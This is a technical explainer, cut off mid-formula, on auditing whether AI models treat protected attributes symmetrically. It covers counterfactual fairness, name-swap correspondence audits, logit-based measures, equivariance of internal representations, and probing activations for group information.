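# Auditing whether AI models treat protected attributes symmetrically in their internal representations

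## Fairness tests that swap one attribute, and what they leave unseen

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, gender or age, for which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. When a model helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a hospital bed, testers commonly check for discrimination with an attribute swap. They change one protected attribute in the input, keep the rest fixed, and run the model again. If the decisions or scores stay the same across a stated set of inputs, the model has output parity on those inputs.

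A test that swaps one attribute needs only the model's answers. Large language models are the text-predicting networks behind chatbots and a growing number of screening tools, and anyone who has a model's parameters can also record and change its intermediate calculations. Researchers have begun to make the same swap and examine how it affects those calculations. Most of the direct experiments date from 2025 and 2026 and cover a handful of open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. The swap comes from older work in causal theory and labour economics.

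### Flips and counterfactuals

The formal version of the idea is counterfactual fairness. For Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, a decision is fair towards a person if it is the same in the actual world and in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols:

$$\Pr\big[\hat{Y}_{a}=y \,\big|\, x, a\big]=\Pr\big[\hat{Y}_{a'}=y \,\big|\, x, a\big]$$

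for every outcome $y$ and every value $a'$ that the attribute can take. Here $a$ is the person's actual value of the protected attribute $A$, $x$ stands for their other recorded characteristics $X$, and $\hat{Y}$ is the model's prediction. The subscript $a'$ means "set the attribute to $a'$ and let everything it influences change with it". Background factors that nothing else in the causal model brings about, such as talent, stay as they are; the letter for them is $U$. Both sides concern the same real person, the one whose file actually reads $x$ and $a$.

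Their loan example shows why that subscript matters. Suppose people repay loans if they have jobs, and getting a job depends on qualifications and on whether the employer is prejudiced against group $a$. A qualified applicant from group $a$ who met a prejudiced employer has no job and will default. Had the same applicant belonged to group $a'$, with the same qualifications and the same employer, they would have the job and would repay. A lender who predicts default perfectly would refuse the applicant in the first case and accept them in the second. Both predictions are correct, but the lender still violates counterfactual fairness, because group membership caused the default through the employer's prejudice.

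A plain flip changes only the group stated on the same application and leaves "unemployed" in place. A lending model that uses only employment status rejects both versions. It passes the plain flip but fails the counterfactual test.

The disagreement can also run the other way. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars, while members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. Write the taste for red as $X=\alpha A+\beta U$ and the accident rate as $Y=\gamma U$, where $U$ is aggressiveness. An insurer that prices on colour alone never looks at race, so a flip of the race field changes nothing, yet the price depends on race through colour. An insurer that fits a linear model to both colour and race arrives at

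$$\hat{Y}=\frac{\gamma}{\beta}X-\frac{\alpha\gamma}{\beta}A=\gamma U$$

The second term cancels the part of the colour preference that comes from race, leaving only aggressiveness. Neither counterfactual fairness nor passing the plain flip implies the other. This price is counterfactually fair, but it fails the plain flip because changing $A$ while holding $X$ fixed changes the price.

Running the full counterfactual takes three steps: infer $U$ from the person's file, set the attribute to its new value, and recompute whatever the attribute affects. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, work through the example of a law-school applicant whose grade average is the sum of a baseline, a contribution from race, a contribution from sex and a personal remainder. If only race changes, from $q$ to $q'$, the new grade average is the old one plus $w(q'-q)$, where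 $w$ is the weight of race in the causal model. The entrance test score shifts in the same way, so the school's model receives a different grade average and test score as well as a different race.

All of this requires someone to supply a causal model. Kusner and colleagues concede that the model's equations are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that the tester must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to ours. In *Peer-induced Fairness*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2024) point out that observed data often cannot determine the counterfactual probability. Their own example, a woman's loan application, keeps the rest of her profile unchanged, so it is closer to swapping one attribute than to a counterfactual derived from a causal model.

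Fairness tests on language models nearly always flip one attribute and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. This is useful for studying a model's internals, because any systematic difference between the two computations must come from the part of the prompt that changed. However, a flip cannot show whether the unchanged parts already carry the effects of discrimination.

### Matched-pair audits

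Economists tested for discrimination by varying the names on CVs long before anyone tried this with language models. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received four CVs, two of higher quality and two of lower quality. Within each pair, the researchers randomly gave one CV a distinctively African-American name and the other a distinctively White name. No employer saw the same CV under two names, but the comparison works because random assignment made names unrelated to CV quality across the whole experiment.

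Applications with white names drew callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time, and those with African-American names 6.45 per cent. Counted by advertisement, 88 per cent of employers treated the two groups equally, but this may be weak evidence of fairness because 83 per cent of employers called nobody. Among the 220 advertisements that produced any callback, employers treated the groups alike in only 63, or 29 per cent.

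In the experiment, better CVs raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for White names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for African-American names, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. The name seems to have affected how much the rest of the CV counted, as well as the overall callback rate.

A name only suggests race, and some employers may not have noticed the cue. Kusner and colleagues describe randomised names as an intervention on one aspect of race, "race perception". This limit also applies to tests of language models. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, wrote 70 yes-or-no scenarios, from mortgages to parole, and filled them with combinations of age, gender and race to make 9,450 prompts. In a second version, they replaced the stated race and gender with a name. Most of the race and gender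 effects in Claude 2.0, the model they tested, were smaller when the prompt gave only a name. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, proposed the economists' design, the correspondence experiment, as a general method for auditing such models.

Language models remove one limit of the original because a tester can submit the same CV under both names to the same model, which has no memory of the first submission. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* with 24,024 pairs for each of 14 models, asking for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to call the candidate.

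### What counts as a difference

The simplest measure is the number of decisions that change when the name is swapped. It should be kept separate from the gap in approval rates, which can be near zero even when there are many reversals, because they can cancel out. In the results of Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had a gap of 0.14 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. But only the White-sounding name got a yes in 871 pairs, and only the Black-sounding name did in 904, so the decision changed in about 7.4 per cent of pairs. Gemma-4-31B-it had a larger gap, 0.67 points in favour of Black-sounding names, but changed its decision in only 2.3 per cent of pairs. Some of these reversals may have nothing to do with race, since any new name might tip a borderline case. The design included no pairs with two White-sounding or two Black-sounding names, which would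 show how often that happens.

Decisions are coarse, and a language model supplies finer numbers. It gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) a raw score, the logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Tamkin and colleagues take the probabilities of the two permitted answers and compute

$$p_{\text{norm}}(\text{yes})=\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})}$$

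A tester can compare the probability of a yes answer before and after the swap, or compare the difference between the two logits, $z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}}$. These measure the same quantity on different scales, since the logit difference equals the log-odds between the two answers, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes. However, the same change can look large on one scale and small on the other. A rise of 1.0 in log-odds takes a probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but near certainty the same rise barely changes the probability. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives an extreme example, in which moving from 99 to 99.9999 per cent adds less than one percentage point but requires a logit increase of 9.22.

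An applicant might have a logit difference of 4.6 under one name and 6.6 under another. The model answers yes both times, and the probability of yes changes by less than a percentage point. For a second applicant, changing the name moves the logit difference from 0.1 to −0.1, which reverses the decision. An auditor who counts changed decisions would find only the second case. Comparing logits would make the first case stand out far more, because its shift is ten times as large.

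The right measure depends on the purpose. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports a difference in probabilities alongside the logit difference because it stays between −1 and 1 and is easier to compare across prompts. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) supports keeping logits for studying a model's internals because they reveal parts of the model that push an answer down, even when the answer's probability is already too close to zero to show the effect. A rejected applicant cares about the decision, but a large shift in score under an unchanged decision is a good place to start looking for unequal treatment inside the model.

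### Parity on which prompts?

A parity result applies only to the prompts tested, whatever the measure. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, varied the requests they gave to one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked for texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, and flagged the model if stereotyped keywords appeared in more than 5 per cent of the texts for any group. Every group exceeded this limit when the model continued a story, with the worst reaching 23 per cent, but none did when it wrote a personnel memo. The four groups looked nearly identical when the results were pooled over all the requests. The rule concerns the level of stereotyping rather than a gap in decisions, but a test of either covers only the prompts it uses.

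Yes-or-no decisions may be steadier. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models in hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only by name, and asked for ratings, decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a difference that survived statistical correction, and rewording the instructions made no detectable difference in the hiring cases where they tried it. They still draw a narrow conclusion: "An audit certifies the interface and wording it tests." One reason is that the models could recognise the test. When shown several identical applications under different names and asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when the applications also varied in quality. The models ranked the identical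 applications equal, but they did the same when the only difference was a hobby, so these ties may mean only that identical files got identical ranks.

An attribute swap can be incomplete. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites findings that models make racist decisions on the basis of dialect alone, and that the prose of CVs reveals demographic identity even after identifying details are removed. Changing only the name leaves those cues in place. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) criticize swaps from word lists for ignoring grammar, context and indirect references. They used a language model to rewrite the text instead. Asked to make a comment about headscarves "not about Muslims", the model substituted yarmulkes, which a word list might well have missed. It also replaced the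 Muslim woman with a Jewish man, changing gender along with religion.

### From text to activations

A model's answer is the last step of a long calculation. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step carries information between positions, so the vector at the word "applicant" can include information from a name three lines earlier. A second step then processes the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its result to a running vector, called the residual stream, instead of overwriting it. The numbers the network computes at a given layer for a given input are its activations.

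After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the closeness of the match gives that token's logit. The difference between the "yes" and "no" logits is, apart from a rescaling, one weighted sum of the final vector's entries, of which there may be several thousand, so two quite different vectors can give the same sum.

A direction is a vector in the model's activation space along which some concept varies. To find one for perceived gender, a researcher might average the activations over many prompts with female names and subtract the average over matching prompts with male names. The position of a new activation along this direction then indicates which gender the text suggests. A feature is an internal unit or direction that responds to one recognisable property of the input, such as a mention of maternity leave.

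Researchers can read a model's activations, which leaves the calculation unchanged, or alter them. The usual tool for reading is a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover an attribute from the activations. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* instead translates the activations at each layer into scores for the possible answers to a multiple-choice question, to see where in the network the choice appears. A successful reading shows that the information is present, but not that the decision depends on it. For example, a model that has to write "she" correctly in its next sentence needs to keep track of gender, even if gender does not affect its loan decision.

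If altering part of a model's activations changes its decision, the decision depends on that part. Steering adds a chosen vector while the model runs, and erasure removes the part of the activations that carries an attribute. Patching replaces activations from one run with those recorded in another. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* uses patching on the same multiple-choice questions to find which layers affect the answer. These interventions can also mislead, however. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that a patch that simply damages the model may lower the score of the wrong answer, and so appear to strengthen the right one.

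With these tools, auditors can use the attribute swap to test what happens inside the model and investigate three questions that they can't answer from outputs alone. When a White-sounding name replaces a Black-sounding one, does the model exchange one set of features for a matching set that serves the same function? Can two applicants receive equal decisions through unequal processing? If so, which methods of reading or altering activations would detect it?

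## What symmetry inside a model means, and why equal outputs do not guarantee it

A symmetry is a change that leaves something the same. The change considered here is swapping the protected attribute, so if $x$ is an application, $gx$ is the same application with that attribute swapped. If the attribute has two values, swapping twice restores the original, so "swap" and "do nothing" together form a group in the mathematical sense, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. The model's score is $f(x)$, and its activations at some layer are $h(x)$.

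### Three tests

The weakest test concerns the output alone, which should be invariant:

$$f(gx)=f(x)$$

This is output parity for scores, written as an equation. A stronger test looks at the activations and asks whether the swap merely exchanges features:

$$h(gx)=P\,h(x)$$

Here $P$ is a permutation, a matrix that only reorders the entries of a vector. It might pair a feature that responds to women's names with one that responds just as strongly to men's names, and a feature for years of experience with itself. Mathematicians call this kind of symmetry equivariance. The same $P$ has to work for every applicant, because an auditor who could choose a new $P$ for each one would find matches too easily. Researchers can search for such pairs with group crosscoders, networks trained to find features that correspond across versions of an input.

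Causal symmetry also requires paired features to have equal effects on the decision. Let $e_i(x)$ be the amount by which the score falls when someone sets feature $i$ to zero, and let $\pi(i)$ be the partner that $P$ gives it. Then

$$e_i(x)=e_{\pi(i)}(gx)$$

An auditor should apply the tests cumulatively, because exchanged features alone do not guarantee equal scores. A later layer might give one feature in a pair more weight than the other. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, causal symmetry means that both features in a pair have the same weight. Equal weights then produce equal scores, but unequal weights can also produce them.

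### A worked example

For example, a small network might score applicants on merit, $q$, and also receive a flag, $b$, which is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. It has three hidden units, $u=q$, $v=b$ and $w=b$, and the score is $u-v+w$. Unit $v$ subtracts a point from the score of every member of B, and unit $w$ adds it back, so every applicant's score equals their merit, whichever group they belong to.

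The hidden unit values are $(2,0,0)$ for the applicant from A and $(2,1,1)$ for the applicant from B, and reordering the units cannot make the two lists match. Removing $w$ leaves A's score at 2 but lowers B's to 1, so with a pass mark of 1.5, only B now fails. The same pattern occurs in causal analysis when an attribute's direct and indirect effects cancel.

We now add two units for group A, $v'$ with weight −1 and $w'$ with weight +1, which both equal 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B. The swap exchanges $v$ with $v'$ and $w$ with $w'$, and removing the compensating unit lowers either applicant's score by one point. The network passes all three tests, although it still contains a penalty for each group.

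Finally, we change the weights on $v'$ and $w'$ to −5 and +5. Applicant A still scores $2-5+5=2$. The hidden units have not changed, so they still permute, but removing $w'$ lowers A's score by five points, while removing $w$ lowers B's by only one.

| Network | Scores of A and B | After removing $w$ and $w'$ | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$, $v$, $w$ only | 2 and 2 | 2 and 1 | Output invariance |
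| With $v'$, $w'$ at −1 and +1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | All three |
| With $v'$, $w'$ at −5 and +5 | 2 and 2 | −3 and 1 | Output invariance and feature exchange |

An auditor who only looked at decisions might miss the problem in the last network, because both applicants fail when $w$ and $w'$ are removed completely. Weakening $w$ and $w'$ by a fifth reveals it, because B then scores 1.8 and passes, while A scores 1 and fails.

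Further training changes a model's weights, as does compressing the model to make it cheaper to run. Either can upset the cancellation, though less neatly than deleting a unit. In a real network, $v$ and $w$ would also be imperfect copies, and an unusual prompt might activate the penalty without the compensation. Parity that depends on two large terms cancelling is more fragile than parity in a network that never had the penalty.

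### Absent, or present and handled alike

A network whose score is $q$, with no other units, also passes every test. Its hidden layer is itself invariant, $h(gx)=h(x)$, so no probe could recover the attribute there. The balanced five-unit network gives the same scores and also favours no group, but a probe could read the attribute from $v$ alone without error.

A probe also cannot distinguish the balanced network from the lopsided one with weights of −5 and +5. The two networks differ only in the weights after the hidden layer, so their hidden activations are identical for every applicant. Any method that only reads that layer will give the same result for both. To tell them apart, an auditor has to inspect the later weights or change the activations and see how the score changes.

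A language model often has to represent a protected attribute, as it does with gender to choose pronouns. It is therefore more useful to check whether the model handles the attribute the same way for both groups than whether the attribute is absent.

### When equal outputs force matching features

The worked example relies on two copies of the same unit. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) examines whether equal outputs force a network to be symmetric inside when it doesn't use this kind of construction. It covers networks built on the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Bökman and Kahl start from the intuition that a network should not be able to lose a symmetry in the middle and recover it at the end.

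In one sense this is always true. If we treat all hidden states that lead to the same output as one state, the swap acts consistently on the merged states. This does not help an auditor, because it would merge $(2,0,0)$ and $(2,1,1)$ in the worked example and hide the difference the auditor needs to detect.

With the hidden states left as they are, a very small counterexample is enough. Bökman and Kahl take a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output,

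$$f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x),\qquad W_1=(1\;\;0),\qquad W_2=0$$

The output is always zero, so exchanging the two inputs cannot change it. But the hidden unit depends only on the first input. After the exchange, it holds what used to be the second input, which no fixed rule can compute from the unit's old value. Setting $W_1$ to zero as well gives a network with the same outputs and a symmetric hidden layer. The asymmetry in the original network is harmless because nothing depends on the hidden unit, but a probe would still find it.

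For positive results, they needed to know which changes can pass through ReLU. They use a lemma from Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. If $A$ and $B$ are invertible matrices and

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)=B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\quad\text{for every }x$$

then $A=B=PD$, where $P$ is a permutation and $D$ multiplies each entry by a positive number. In other words, one can reorder the units and rescale them, but not mix them. To see why mixing fails, take the values 1 and −1. Adding them before applying ReLU gives 0, while applying ReLU to each and then adding gives 1.

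Rescaling matters in an audit because comparing raw activations can suggest a mismatch between two features that contribute equally to the score. For example, a feature for group B might activate twice as strongly as its partner for group A but have half the outgoing weight.

Bökman and Kahl then consider a two-layer network in which $W_1$ and $W_2$ are both square and invertible. If its outputs respond symmetrically to a swap, its hidden layer must too. Because $W_1$ loses no information, swapping the input causes a specific linear change just before ReLU. Likewise, the change in the output can be traced back through $W_2$ to a linear change just after ReLU. These two changes must agree, and by the lemma they can only be a scaled permutation.

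A lending model produces a single score, so its last matrix cannot be invertible. A companion result covers that case, provided $W_1$ is still invertible and every hidden unit affects the output. If the score never changes under the swap, the swap exchanges hidden units in pairs or leaves them in place, and each unit contributes exactly as much to the score as its partner does after the swap. For such a network, output parity on every possible input would guarantee causal symmetry too.

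This result does not apply to the worked example because $v$ and $w$ are copies, which an invertible first layer cannot produce. Bökman and Kahl call invertibility a strong assumption. A transformer's hidden layers usually have several times as many units as inputs, so their weight matrices are not square and therefore not invertible. The result also requires equal scores on every possible input, and an audit covers only some. Bökman and Kahl describe an image classifier whose pictures always contain the same shape facing both left and right. A network that detects only the left-facing shape gives the same answer for each picture and its mirror image, even though it has no detector for the right-facing shape.

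Small networks may do better without symmetry. The function $|x|$ is the same for $x$ and $-x$, but a network with one ReLU unit and no bias can only output zero if its layers are symmetric. Without that constraint, it can match $|x|$ for positive $x$. With two units, one for each sign, a symmetric network can compute $|x|$ exactly.

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to deeper networks. It assumes that the weights are identifiable, meaning that any other weights that compute the same function differ only by a permitted relabelling of the hidden units. Swapping the input has the same effect as leaving it alone and changing the first layer's weights. If the output is symmetric, the changed network computes the same function as the original, so the two must differ only by a relabelling. This relabelling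 is how the swap acts on the hidden units.

Idle or duplicate units can break the assumption. When they do, mathematicians hope to show that some other network with the same outputs has symmetric layers. In the worked example, this would be the network that scores on $q$ alone, but its symmetry would not show that the original network, the one being audited, is symmetric. Identifiability is also unsettled for deep ReLU networks and standard attention, and the theory does not cover skip connections, which create the residual stream.

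### Mirrored photographs

Training might lead networks towards symmetric layers even where no theorem requires it. Bökman and Kahl tested this with photographs, because a mirrored picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. They trained several types of image classifier, about twenty of each, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

Researchers looked for matching features by mirroring every filter in a trained network, reordering the mirrored filters to match the originals as closely as possible, and averaging the weights of the two versions. If every filter has a mirrored partner or is its own mirror image, the averaged network is nearly identical to the original and stays accurate. Otherwise, the averaging blends filters that detect different features.

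Networks trained in the ordinary way, on both original and mirrored photographs, lost 4.0 per cent of their accuracy in this merger, only slightly less than the 5.1 per cent lost when merging two separately trained networks. Their outputs were not very symmetric either, with a relative difference of 0.28 between a photograph and its mirror image. Adding a penalty for unequal outputs during training cut that difference to 0.06 and the accuracy lost in the merger to 0.2 per cent. Although the penalty applied only to outputs, the networks also developed matching filters.

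Of two larger networks trained on ImageNet, however, the one with more symmetric outputs had the worse internal match. An older supervised network had an output difference of 0.23 and lost 3.8 per cent of its accuracy in the merger. A network trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels, had a smaller output difference of 0.17 but lost 16.6 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the search for matching filters, which was imperfect and ignored the rescaling that the lemma permits.

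The choice of activation function matters as well. Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce photographs, again with a penalty for treating mirror images differently. They then fitted one linear map from the activations for an image to those for its mirror image, and tested it on fresh inputs. After the first layer, the median relative error was 0.03 for networks using tanh and 0.40 for those using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. After the next linear layer, the GELU error fell to 0.11. The explanation is an identity that holds for both GELU and ReLU:

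$$\sigma(x)-\sigma(-x)=x$$

Two units with opposite inputs can together pass a value through unchanged, so the symmetry can reappear one step later even if it was not a simple swap of units in between. An auditor who checked only the first layer would report a large asymmetry.

In a version with an attention layer, two of the eight attention heads (parallel components that determine which positions the layer reads from) swapped roles when the picture was mirrored. Such swaps can therefore occur between whole components of a model as well as between single units.

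### Why the lemma does not bind the residual stream

The lemma depends on an activation function that acts on each unit separately, and a transformer's residual stream has none. Layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices, and for a layer with no activation function, Godfrey and colleagues list every invertible matrix as permissible. They also show that skip connections change their result, because the layers these connections join must all use the same matrix.

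Normalisation, a step in which each layer rescales the residual stream vector before using it, limits how the stream can be transformed without changing the model's outputs. Many open-weight models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Rotating or reflecting a vector does not change its size. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains that, once the gains have been folded into the neighbouring weights, one can apply any rotation or reflection to the whole stream and adjust the weights to match, which gives an equivalent model.

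With the gains left in place, one can generally only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs without changing what the model computes, as Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*. Coordinate 17 in one model may therefore be minus coordinate 203 in another that computes the same function. When Sweeney randomly reordered the coordinates of Llama-3.1-8B and flipped their signs, its logits changed by less than 0.0001.

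Swapping names might rotate one direction in the residual stream into another, with both spread over thousands of coordinates, so the model could be symmetric even if no single coordinate mapped to another. An auditor could look for a fixed rotation $Q$ that maps the activations for each prompt to those for its swapped version, $h(gx)\approx Q\,h(x)$. But a rotation of a 4,096-dimensional stream has about 8.4 million free parameters and could fit a few hundred pairs of prompts largely by chance, so the auditor would need to test it on pairs not used to fit it.

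Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates of the residual stream carry special significance in trained models, although theory gives no reason for it. The paper tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. The feedforward network in each transformer layer applies an activation function to its hidden units, so searching for matching units makes more sense there than in the residual stream.

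Transformers can learn symmetries from examples. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained very small transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes. After the models were trained on 16 rotated copies of each shape, their attention patterns for new shapes hardly changed when the shapes were rotated. Attention depends only on the differences between the scores a position gives to the others, so those scores could all shift by the same amount without changing the pattern. The symmetry was approximate, and combinations of rotation, translation and scaling were harder to learn than each one separately.

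### Averaging over swaps

Engineers can also impose symmetry on a model. In *Equi-Tuning*, Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues (2022) define fairness for a text generator using a swap on its vocabulary. They group counterparts such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen" into lists and call these words equality words. All other words, such as "engineer" and "chess", are neutral. The swap $g$ replaces each equality word with the next one in its list, returning to the first after the last, and leaves neutral words unchanged. Applying $g$ as many times as there are demographic groups restores the original text, so the swaps form a cyclic group.

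A model has group-theoretic fairness if, for every opening text $X_1$ and continuation $X_2$,

$$\Pr(gX_2\mid gX_1)=\Pr(X_2\mid X_1)$$

Symmetry requires "dad" to be as likely after "he is a" as "mom" is after "she is a". A neutral continuation must be equally likely after either opening. After a neutral opening, such as a sentence about a doctor, "he" and "she" must be equally likely. This last requirement goes beyond an ordinary attribute swap, because a neutral prompt has no attribute to swap.

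To make an existing model $M$ satisfy the definition, Basu and colleagues run it on every swapped version of the text, reverse the swap in each output, and average:

$$M_G(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}g^{-1}M(gx)$$

Here $|G|$ is the number of versions. Suppose a model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.02 after "He worked as a" and 0.10 after "She worked as a". The averaged model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.06 after both prompts.

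They applied this to GPT-2, without further training, for pairs of groups defined by gender, race and sexual orientation. For each group, they generated 500 short texts about how respected a person was and 500 about the person's occupation. A separate classifier then rated how favourably each text portrayed its subject. Averaging reduced the gaps in ratings between groups and barely changed how well the model predicted ordinary text. The small gaps that remained came from the classifier, which rated the same sentence differently when "gay" replaced "straight".

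The guarantee applies only to the averaged output. The method requires the swap to be defined for the model's input and output, and it does not change the layers in between. If someone averages the two runs of the three-unit network from the worked example and then removes $w$, one run gives 2 and the other gives 1. Both applicants still receive 1.5, but the underlying network is as asymmetric as before. Together, the two runs form a larger network that would pass all three tests, because the swap exchanges the two runs. An auditor therefore has to test the underlying model separately, particularly if its operator might later drop the second run to save money.

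Averaging can also combine a good calculation with a bad one. Basu, Katdare and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models*, found that averaging performed poorly on several tasks when the model received no further training. They suspect that pretrained models produce better features for some versions of an input than for others, and propose a weighted average that favours the better ones. The outputs remain symmetric, but the weights are there to compensate for processing that is not.

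Averaging over several attributes at once needs a run for every combination of values, so three attributes with five values each require 125 runs. *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (Baltaji, Basu and Varshney, 2023) presents a method whose computation grows with the sum of the numbers of values instead of their product, but the resulting model is less flexible.

### Where exact symmetry is the wrong demand

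All of this mathematics assumes that the swap is reversible, but some English words have no fixed counterpart. "Her" becomes "him" in "I met her" but "his" in "her loan". Both "him" and "his" become "her" in the other direction, so no permutation of the vocabulary exchanges the pronouns correctly. "White" and "Black" are counterparts when they describe people, but not in "the White House".

Basu and colleagues acknowledge that sorting a huge vocabulary into equality and neutral words "might not be an easy task". Their relaxed version adds a third class, general words, for those that fit neither description. The swap does not apply to these words, and the model's probabilities for them need not match. As a result, the guarantee covers individual words outside this class but no longer covers whole sentences.

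Names are even harder to pair, because Lakisha could be matched with Emily or Anne equally well. Each name also suggests an age, a social class and perhaps a region. An auditor can average activations over many names from each group, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with employer callbacks, but this tests whether the groups match on average, not whether each feature has a counterpart.

Cultural details may have no counterpart in another group. If a language model rewrites a comment about headscarves to be about yarmulkes, as in the test by Fryer and colleagues, rewriting it back may not restore the original.

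In medicine, equal answers can be wrong. Doctors commonly diagnose anaemia when haemoglobin falls below 130 grams per litre in men or 120 in women who are not pregnant. By these thresholds, a man at 125 has anaemia but a woman does not, so a model that gives both the same answer must be wrong about one of them. If an accurate model assigns anaemia a probability of 1 for the man and 0 for the woman, averaging each prediction with the one the model makes when the patient's sex is swapped changes both to 0.5.

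A better swap would change the patient's sex and shift the reading by 10 grams, so that a man at 125 corresponds to a woman at 115. An accurate model would be symmetric under this change. Like the law-school counterfactual, this swap requires knowledge from outside the model, in this case the size of the shift. No such adjustment exists for a patient with a suspected ectopic pregnancy, so an auditor has to leave that case out.

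## Measuring what models encode about a group when their answers look neutral

Researchers first documented the gap between neutral-looking behaviour and biased internals in word embeddings, the fixed vectors that older language systems stored for each word. Engineers had tried to remove gender bias by deleting the part of each neutral word's vector that lay along a gender direction, roughly the line from "she" to "he", which left "nurse" equally close to both. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that "nurse" was still near words with the same stereotype, such as "receptionist" and "caregiver". When they sorted the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters by position alone, the clusters matched the words' original bias with 92.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.9 per cent before the deletion. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing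 Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, studied networks that predict a person's occupation from a biography. One remedy, discarding training examples until each occupation had as many women as men, made the predictions much less biased but left about as much gender information in the activations as before.

### Three ways to read activations

The simplest reading compares two runs. An auditor gives the model an application $x$ and its swapped version $gx$, records the activations at layer $\ell$ both times, and computes how far apart they are relative to their size:

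$$d_\ell(x)=\frac{\lVert h_\ell(gx)-h_\ell(x)\rVert}{\lVert h_\ell(x)\rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Dividing by length makes layers easier to compare, because activations tend to get larger in later layers.

A large distance does not imply unequal treatment. In the previous section's worked example, the three-unit network penalises and compensates only group B. Its activations for the two applicants are $(2,0,0)$ and $(2,1,1)$, which are about 1.4 apart. The balanced five-unit network treats the groups alike, but its activations are $(2,0,0,1,1)$ and $(2,1,1,0,0)$, which are 2 apart. Its distance is larger with or without the division.

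To train a linear probe, a researcher labels a set of texts by group, records the activations for each, and fits

$$\hat{y}=g(Wh_\ell+b)$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and the offset $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. They then measure accuracy on texts left out of the training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that low accuracy may only mean that the probe is too simple to extract the information.

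Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, used probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They took real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name. A probe trained on activations averaged over each prompt identified the name's gender with at most 71.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also rewrote the requests in two styles, one direct and one with more of the hedges, tag questions and "we" that linguists associate with women's writing. A probe distinguished these styles with 98.8 per cent accuracy.

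A researcher can compute a gender direction from pairs of words such as "woman" and "man" instead of training a probe to learn it from labelled examples. If the direction is scaled to length 1, its dot product with a new activation is the activation's projection, which is positive if the activation leans towards the female words and negative if it leans towards the male ones. The researcher can also find which of the model's word vectors are closest to the activation. This also works for images in models that process images and text together.

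### Pictures of people whose gender is hidden

A vision-language model cuts a picture into patches, converts the patches into vectors called visual tokens, and passes them through the same layers as text. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, wanted to know what these tokens encode when the picture does not reveal a worker's gender. They made two equally long lists of words, one with terms such as "woman" and "wife" and the other with terms such as "man" and "husband". They projected each visual token into the space of the model's word vectors, found the $k$ closest words on the lists, and calculated

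$$\mathrm{LALS}(t,\ell)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{N}_k(v_t^\ell)}g_i$$

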